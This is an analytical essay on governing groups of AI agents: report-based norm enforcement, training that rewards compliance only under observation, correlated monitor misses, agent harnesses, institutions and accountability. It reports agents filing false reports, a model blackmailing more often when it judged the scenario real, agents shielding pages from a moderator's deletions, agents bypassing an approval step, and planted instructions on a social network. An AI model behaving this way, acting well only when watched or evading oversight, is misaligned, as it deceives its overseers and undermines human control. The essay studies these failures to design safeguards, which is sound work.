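A group can also punish the wrong members. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated three settings in which agents competed: marketing products on social media, answering chatbot users and fishing a shared lake. Only half the agents were inclined to comply. Any agent could report another, and at first every report led to the target's removal.

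Some of the bad agents were models trained on bad advice and insecure code, but not on examples of misusing reports. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they filed many false reports against competitors, and the group lost good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because a fishing agent gains most by removing whoever takes too many fish, while a marketing agent gains by removing any rival.

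The remedy that worked most consistently was to keep a record of each reporter. An agent with *v* reports confirmed as valid and *f* found to be false gets the reliability score

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

Every agent starts with a score of 2/3. Reports from a low-scoring agent carry less weight, and it takes more of them to trigger a check. But an agent that alternates true and false reports can stay near 0.5 forever, so in the stricter version each false report counts for more than the last. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, an agent with three false reports and no valid ones falls from 0.67 to about 0.10.

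The table shows how well each method separated bad agents from good ones when the bad agents came from the specially trained models. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random.

| How the group handles reports | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checks each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also removes anyone who files a false report | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
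| Weighs reports by the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Does the same, with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters backfired among the chatbots because both the good agents and the small model that checked the reports sometimes made mistakes. Escalating penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

These scores measure how well a group identifies its bad members, not whether the threat of removal made anyone behave better. The removed agents also couldn't come back under new names, which they might be able to do on the open internet.

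### "Norms at a Price", premise by premise

When nobody is watching, an agent's compliance depends on what it learned in training. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn argued in September 2026 that reinforcement learning can guarantee only conditional compliance, meaning that an agent follows a norm when someone might notice a breach. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, November 2026) set out the argument as seven premises and strengthened it.

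Baum and colleagues argue that alignment training teaches norms only by rewarding behaviour that somebody scores. Developers also give models written rules to read, but Baum and colleagues argue that a model learns how to treat those rules from scored behaviour too. A model that respects the rules and one that follows them only when this is rewarded behave identically wherever someone checks. They concede that training on demonstrations or explanatory documents attaches no penalty to a breach, so their argument about penalties doesn't cover everything developers do.

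The second premise is that a reward can teach a norm only as a penalty to be weighed against gains. "Never disclose a private message" becomes "disclosure loses 5 points", and a gain of 6 outweighs that penalty even if everyone is watching. In the compliance condition, a large enough gain can outweigh even an internal cost *m*.

This looks like the weakest step, because a training score is a number but the model needn't store it as one. A model that never considers disclosing a message earns the same score as one that weighs the idea and rejects it. Baum and colleagues accept that a real constraint might emerge inside the network, but say nothing in the training objective selects for it. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's subtitle that alignment training "cannot instill norms".

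The third premise, that training penalises a breach only when someone notices it, is hard to deny. The records therefore can't show whether a model always complies or does so only where someone would notice. Developers can disguise tests as real use, but Baum and colleagues reply that a pass counts only if the model couldn't recognise the test.

The best argument for relying on tests is that models don't recognise them perfectly. Suppose a model follows a rule only when it thinks it is being tested, and it mistakes 10% of disguised tests for real use. In 1,000 such tests it would be caught breaking the rule about 100 times, so a model that never breaks it probably isn't of this kind. But nobody can confirm the 10% figure, and it should shrink as models improve.

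The fourth premise, added in November, is that training also rewards finishing the task, and that sometimes only an unnoticed breach can finish it. For example, suppose training includes 100 purchases, each worth 1 point if completed. In ten of them, only a breach will complete the purchase. Monitors would notice six of those ten breaches and deduct 3 points for each one they notice.

| Policy | Points |
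|---|---|
| Always complies | 90 |
| Breaches whenever it helps | 90 + 10 − 18 = 82 |
| Breaches only where nobody would notice | 90 + 4 = 94 |

Training favours the conditional policy. This adds substantially to the September work of Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, who did not say which policy a model would learn. But the advantage depends on the scoring. If an honest "I can't do this" earns 0.8 points, the conditional policy scores 98.8 and the policy that always complies scores 98, so the gap falls from 4 points to 0.8. Baum and colleagues agree that rewarding agents for stopping makes breaches rarer, but stress that it can't rule them out.

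Baum and colleagues' fifth premise is that agents in use act mostly where nobody scores them, can often tell when someone does, and can sometimes change whether anyone notices. In a 2025 experiment they cite, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. But the evidence is mixed: in another study they cite, only five of 25 models showed a similar difference. Models that recognise a test usually behave no differently.

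Baum and colleagues' last two premises are that no gain should justify breaking certain norms, such as keeping confidences or staying within granted permissions, and that relying on an agent to follow these norms requires evidence of how it behaves when unobserved. They say nobody has this evidence, and conclude that developers should make such breaches impossible, for example by removing the agent's access to a file.

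That conclusion is persuasive where software can block the act, and it doesn't depend on the doubtful second premise. It helps less when an agent paraphrases a confidential price in an ordinary email, because a program has to recognise the breach before blocking it. Baum and colleagues admit that such filters can only approximate what they want. Many other norms, such as those against misleading framing, need judgement in each case. For those norms, Baum and colleagues accept that people may have to rely on the agent's dispositions, under oversight.

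The September paper extends the argument to groups. If every agent complies only where others might notice, the group is only as honest as its least observed channel. Baum and colleagues also expect norms to erode as populations grow and mutual observation thins, but observation need not thin with size. If each agent checks ten others, then on average ten agents check each one, whether the population is 12 or 1,200. Repeated contact does become rarer, so a cheat in a large population can keep finding partners who haven't heard about the cheating, unless the agents share a record.

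### When the norm works against people

A harmful norm can meet the compliance condition as well as a good one. Ye and Steinhardt cite earlier work in which pricing agents that competed for profit settled on prices high enough to harm consumers. Suppose the suppliers' agents in the purchasing example share an understanding that they won't undercut each other. An agent that undercuts gains 2, and the others respond by shutting it out of deals worth 1 a round. The understanding holds if they notice at least 22% of price cuts. They would notice nearly all of them on a marketplace with public prices, but a regulator might struggle to detect the understanding.

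Agents can also organise against the people who supervise them. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes agents that shared a wiki. When a moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names starting "ZZZ" so that these would be deleted last. This was closer to a convention than a norm, because every agent wanted the pages to survive and none gained by using another name. According to the paper, nobody has yet systematically analysed how widely agents followed such rules or how they responded to violations.

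Ordinary helpfulness can have a similar effect. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, the owners that acted on requests in the shared channel bypassed a deliberately added approval step. A monitor that looked for hostility between agents would have missed this because the agents were cooperating.

A norm against telling humans would be the most dangerous one for oversight. Baum and colleagues note that, in July, the few agents that considered alerting a person held back partly because they saw no way to do it. A group could also penalise informers. If an agent gained 2 from reporting a problem but lost 9 if its peers excluded it, it would do better to stay silent whenever they could identify it at least 22% of the time. A channel to a person that other agents can't read would lower that probability.

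## Combining safeguards on single agents with rules for groups

Several recent designs combine group norms with safeguards on single agents, because group norms can fail or even protect misconduct, and safeguards on single agents can miss harms that arise between agents. The benefit of adding the second type of protection depends mainly on whether it misses the same cases as the first.

### When a second check helps

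Suppose the firm's monitor misses 5% of bad payments, and a check run by the marketplace misses 30%. If the misses are independent, 1.5% of bad payments (0.05 × 0.30) get past both.

In practice, a payment that looks normal to one check will often look normal to the other. If *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses, the share that gets past both is

*ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)).

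With a correlation of 0.3, this is 0.015 + 0.3 × 0.0999, or about 4.5%.

Out of 1,000 bad payments, the monitor alone misses 50. Adding an independent second check reduces that to 15, but the correlated one reduces it only to 45. A correlation of 0.3 is close to the maximum possible with these miss rates, which is 0.35. At 0.35, the marketplace's check misses every payment the monitor misses, so it adds nothing except false alarms.

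The 0.3 is an example. A firm and a marketplace could estimate the real figure by planting fake bad payments and counting how often both checks miss one. They can lower it by having the two checks use different evidence. For example, the same sentence is unlikely to mislead both a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and a marketplace that compares invoices with deliveries.

The calculation is very different for harms that exist only between agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. A monitor on one station would have recorded ordinary price changes and missed nearly all of the harm, so even a group check that missed 30% of it would have been a big improvement.

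### Why agents built on one model fail together

Agents built on the same model share its weights, so they tend to respond to the same input in the same way. If a sentence hidden in an invoice fools one, it will probably fool the others. Törnberg (2026) warns in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agents that look independent may share models, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement may be weak evidence.

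Suppose ten agents check a supplier's claims, and each misses 30% of the false ones. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss the same false claim about six times in a million. But suppose they all run the same model, which has a blind spot covering 25% of false claims. If each agent independently misses one in 15 of the other false claims, its overall miss rate is still 30%. But all ten together miss just over 25% of false claims, and adding another hundred copies wouldn't bring that below 25%.

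Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. He would also record each reviewer's judgement before that reviewer sees the others', because early communication can spread one agent's mistake to the rest. The firm can do this with its own agents, but it usually can't tell which model a supplier's agent runs on. Reid and colleagues note that the firm would need a shared rule requiring disclosure.

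Different models can also fail together when they react to the same signal. If one energy supplier cuts its price slightly, thousands of shopping agents might switch to it at once. The supplier might then raise its price to cope with the demand, and the agents would all move to the next supplier. Each agent is doing its job correctly, and using a wider variety of models might not stop the cycle.

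### A harness for dealing with other agents

Most harnesses manage an agent's work for its owner. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose a second harness to manage the agent's dealings with other people's agents.

They first tested how well current agents perform without it. Agents for a professor and up to seven students or teaching assistants had to arrange meetings. They ran each set-up ten times. Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in some set-ups, while in others one agent, usually the professor's, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

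Even honest agents struggled to schedule meetings. To arrange a single meeting between the professor and one student, the GPT-5.4 agents exchanged 162 messages on average, largely because they kept thanking each other after the booking. In the mixed set-up, the professor's agent failed every time it had to arrange a group meeting with three or more assistants through separate conversations, because it couldn't combine their replies. Giving each agent one shared context for all its conversations raised the success rate with seven assistants from 0% to 90%.

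A group chat cut the number of messages by a factor of 3 to 25, but it didn't reliably improve success. The chat delivered messages to everyone in the same order, but agents were still writing replies to old messages when new ones arrived.

One faulty agent could stop a group from completing its task. With three assistants in a group chat, honest agents booked the meeting in 90% of runs, both with GPT-5.4 and in a mixed set-up. When one assistant's agent kept making excuses, success fell to 0% with GPT-5.4 and 30% in the mixed set-up. Nobody had specified how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting.

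In another test, an agent falsely claimed that the other party's existing appointment had been cancelled. This worked every time in the GPT-5.4 set-up and in 20–30% of runs in the mixed one. (The researchers had refined the attack on GPT-5.4, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models.)

The proposed harness has five layers:

- **Identity:** each agent signs its messages, so recipients know who it works for.
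- **Ordered communication:** the harness decides whose turn it is before an agent starts writing.
- **Message filters:** each agent has a filter that checks the format of incoming messages, then has a separate, isolated model judge whether the sender has the authority to make the claim.
- **Norms and contracts:** the group agrees who may speak and about what. For valuable tasks, a formal contract lists the permitted steps, which engineers can analyse for deadlocks and unsafe outcomes.
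- **Institutions:** signed records of each conversation let somebody investigate afterwards and revoke an offender's access.

The filters and the institutions make up for each other's weaknesses. A filter can block a message immediately, but it can't recognise every lie. When a false claim gets through, an institution can later establish that it was false, though only after the damage. Both work better with a contract, because without one the filter may have no rule to apply and the investigator may have no agreed breach to punish.

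Chugh and colleagues tested the failures and the group chat, but the full harness is still a proposal. They don't know how much it would slow agents down. Taking turns limits how fast a group can talk, and having a model filter every message adds delay.

### Institutions and separated powers

Törnberg starts with the institutions around agents. He sets out seven principles, including requiring members to contribute to what they use, letting them contest decisions, and keeping humans in charge of a group's goals. His main example is a scientific journal for AI agents, where operators earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them by submitting their own. Since anyone can copy or replace an agent, the journal holds the agent's operator accountable.

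He runs such a journal, MoltJournal, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. He recognises that rules which work for people may not work for agents. For instance, credits could encourage careless reviews or deals between reviewers. He therefore proposes giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules, and measuring the agents' capability separately from whether they stay within limits set by humans. The experiment would be valuable but hasn't produced results yet.

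In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects to letting one agent plan a task, carry it out and judge the result. In his design, one branch sets the rules, another does the work inside sealed hardware, and a third checks the output before releasing it or allowing an irreversible action. Agents have hardware-backed identities and can lose a deposit for breaking the rules.

The paper is an unreviewed working paper from the NetX Foundation, and the design runs on NetX's own blockchain and token. Its main example, an international financial settlement, illustrates the design but doesn't test it. Still, separating the three jobs is sensible and doesn't require a blockchain. The firm can prevent its purchasing agent from changing its own spending limit or confirming its own deliveries.

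### Reputation, incident reports and platform rules

A reputation system shows an agent's past conduct to others before they deal with it. It works only if agents have lasting identities. Reid and colleagues also describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust and then cheats when the stakes are highest.

For example, suppose a seller's agent has a perfect record of 50 completed orders of £100, then takes £8,160 for one order and delivers nothing. A marketplace could reduce this risk by limiting each order to twice the largest one the seller has completed. The seller would then have to complete at least six more orders, worth at least about £8,000 in total, before it could accept one for £8,160.

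On the open internet, it is harder to find anyone who can vouch for the scores. Project NANDA, an MIT initiative, is building a shared registry with signals such as accuracy, timeliness and number of incidents. Reid and colleagues warn that if scores come from agents' reports about one another, the agents can collude to inflate or sabotage them. Ye and Steinhardt used simulations to test a partial remedy, scoring the reporting agents too.

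Incident reports help most when agents have the same weaknesses. Suppose a fraudster sends 200 firms, 20 a day, a fake notice of a changed bank account, and all the firms use monitors built on one model that misses the trick. If no firm shares a report, all 200 lose money. If one victim notices on the first day and the others receive its report by the end of the second, only the first 40 lose money. If each monitor independently had a 5% chance of missing the trick, about ten firms would lose money without a shared report, so a report could prevent far fewer losses.

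Getting firms to report is difficult because each report embarrasses the firm that files it and mostly benefits others. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace make reporting compulsory. The marketplace could also borrow Törnberg's idea and share members' reports only with firms that submit their own.

Platform rules can catch an error that a firm's own software misses. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked the limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A marketplace could require both agents to restate the terms before committing, or give the buyer time to cancel.

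An agent market could also have a circuit breaker, which pauses trading when prices or orders move abnormally. Reid and colleagues would keep the triggers for resource limits secret, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| One shared context for all of an agent's conversations | Chugh and colleagues tested it; large gains in group meetings with mixed models |
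| Group chat with ordered delivery | They tested it; far fewer messages, no reliable gain in success |
| Message filters and formal contracts | Proposal |
| Scores for agents that report others | Tested in simulations by Ye and Steinhardt |
| Review credits | In use at MoltJournal; Törnberg proposes comparing them with other rules |
| Separate rule-setting, work and checking | Proposal by Ruan, with an illustrative case |
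| Cancellation periods, shared incident reports and circuit breakers for agents | Options listed by Reid and colleagues, who didn't test them; stock markets already use circuit breakers |
| Payments marked as made by an agent | In use; Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 |

### The purchase with both levels in place

A combined design for the purchasing agent might work like this.

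1. The firm gives the agent a £10,000 limit and a list of approved suppliers. A monitor checks its actions and reasoning.
2. The two agents negotiate under a contract that permits only certain steps: an offer, a counter-offer or acceptance, a restatement of the terms by both sides, confirmation of delivery by the firm's warehouse, and payment. Each agent's filter rejects steps that are out of order.
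3. The bank holds any agent's payment above £5,000 for 24 hours and shows it to the manager.
4. If something goes wrong, the firm reports it to other companies that use purchasing agents.

In the original purchase, the agent paid early because compaction had removed the instruction to wait for delivery. In the combined design, the firm's filter would block the payment because the warehouse hadn't confirmed delivery. The filter could still block it after compaction because the contract is stored outside the model's context, where compaction can't affect it.

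Other failures leave different safeguards in place:

| What fails | What could still prevent the loss |
|---|---|
| Nobody puts delivery in the contract | The bank's hold, if the manager checks it |
| The supplier's agent claims the parts have arrived | The contract, because only the warehouse can confirm delivery |
| The marketplace stops enforcing its rules | The agent's own spending limit and the firm's filter |
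| Every firm's monitor misses the same fake account number | A report from the first firm to notice |

The report should include the supplier's identifier, the account number, the trick and the model it fooled. It doesn't need the saleswoman's email or the negotiated price.

This protection requires someone to write the contract, and it makes honest suppliers wait an extra day for their money. For a £30 box of screws, the firm's own spending limit is probably enough.

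### Could one level do the job alone?

Ruan argues that the remedy for unsafe agent systems is institutions, not better alignment of individual models. He cites a benchmark in which combined attacks on single agents succeeded 84.3% of the time. That is a good reason not to rely entirely on per-agent defences, but it doesn't show that a group would be safe without them. His own design also confines each agent to restricted hardware.

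Rules for groups can't replace safeguards on single agents, because some harms involve no other agent. If the purchasing agent deletes the firm's records, no supplier or marketplace can stop it. Outsiders can also ignore the rules. A risk assessment cited by Reid and colleagues found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A norm against doing this wouldn't protect an agent that reads such a post and obeys it.

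Enforcement often happens within single agents too. In the design by Chugh and colleagues, an institution can revoke an offender's access, but each agent's filter has to block the offender's messages.

Some evidence supports the opposite claim, that group rules add nothing. The most impressive improvement in the scheduling experiments came from letting each agent combine its own conversations, which required no group rule. A second check also adds nothing if it misses the same cases as the first.

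But a better agent can't solve every problem by itself. When the task didn't say who could postpone the meeting, the professor's agent couldn't determine the right answer. In another experiment, several students' agents each asked about one weekday so that one person could assemble the professor's full calendar. The professor's agent disclosed free times and named appointments in every run. A rule for individual agents against naming appointments would have reduced the leak, but connecting the separate requests would probably have required monitoring the students' agents together.

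### Who answers for a joint outcome

When several people and agents contribute to a loss, somebody has to decide who is responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem that says this can be impossible if agents are autonomous enough. They want any division of responsibility to meet four conditions:

- **Attributability:** only participants who affected the outcome bear responsibility.
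- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, based on what they did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant's share exceeds a set minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and agents influence one another. For example, the manager instructs the purchasing agent, which directs a sub-agent whose results shape the manager's next instruction.

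Each AI agent gets two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy measures how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest product of the two scores among the AI agents in the loop.

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that for some outcomes of the loop, nobody in it can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, and nobody outside it affects the outcome. If the smallest such loop has *n* participants, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, so the conditions conflict when

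Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

With three participants, the threshold is about 0.67. Suppose both agents score 0.9 for executive autonomy and 0.8 for epistemic autonomy, so Λ = 0.72. Each participant can then bear at most 28% of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 84%, which leaves at least 16% unassigned.

The proof assumes that each agent's behaviour is roughly a mixture of what its supervisor wants and its own policy. It also assumes that the links between participants stay fixed and that the feedback between them settles into a stable pattern. Finally, it assumes that anyone who affects an outcome can foresee it to some extent, and that anyone who can foresee an outcome also affects it to some extent. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran 3,000 simulated groups, but as they acknowledge, the simulations checked only that the model is internally consistent. They don't show that real companies resemble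 the model.

Even if the theorem is correct, there are three ways around it. One is to remove the loop, for instance by having people review an agent's work without the agent adapting to their responses. Another is to reduce autonomy.

Tibebu and Shemtaga say that more transparency or auditing can't solve the problem if the level of autonomy stays fixed. But they count greater transparency as a reduction in epistemic autonomy, so it can still help. If reading the agents' reasoning lowers the epistemic autonomy score from 0.8 to 0.7, Λ falls to 0.63 and the shares can add up to 111%.

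The third is to hold a group responsible. Courts already do this through joint and several liability, which lets the victim recover the full loss from any one defendant.

The foreseeability condition is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose someone drops a brick from a bridge with a one-in-six chance of hitting a car, and it hits one. Under this condition, they bear at most one-sixth of the responsibility, and nobody bears the rest. This result is absurd, and it arises even without an AI or a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that an acceptable division of responsibility always exists below the threshold, but they have to assume that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 100%.

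The threshold also rises with the size of the loop, reaching 0.9 for ten participants. In theory, a company could therefore make responsibility easier to assign by adding seven people to a three-member loop, even if none of them understood the agents any better.

A marketplace's terms could reject the foreseeability condition and make each operator responsible for everything its agent agrees to, even if the operator couldn't have predicted it. The purchasing firm would then owe the £8,160 its agent had promised, and the supplier would owe the parts.
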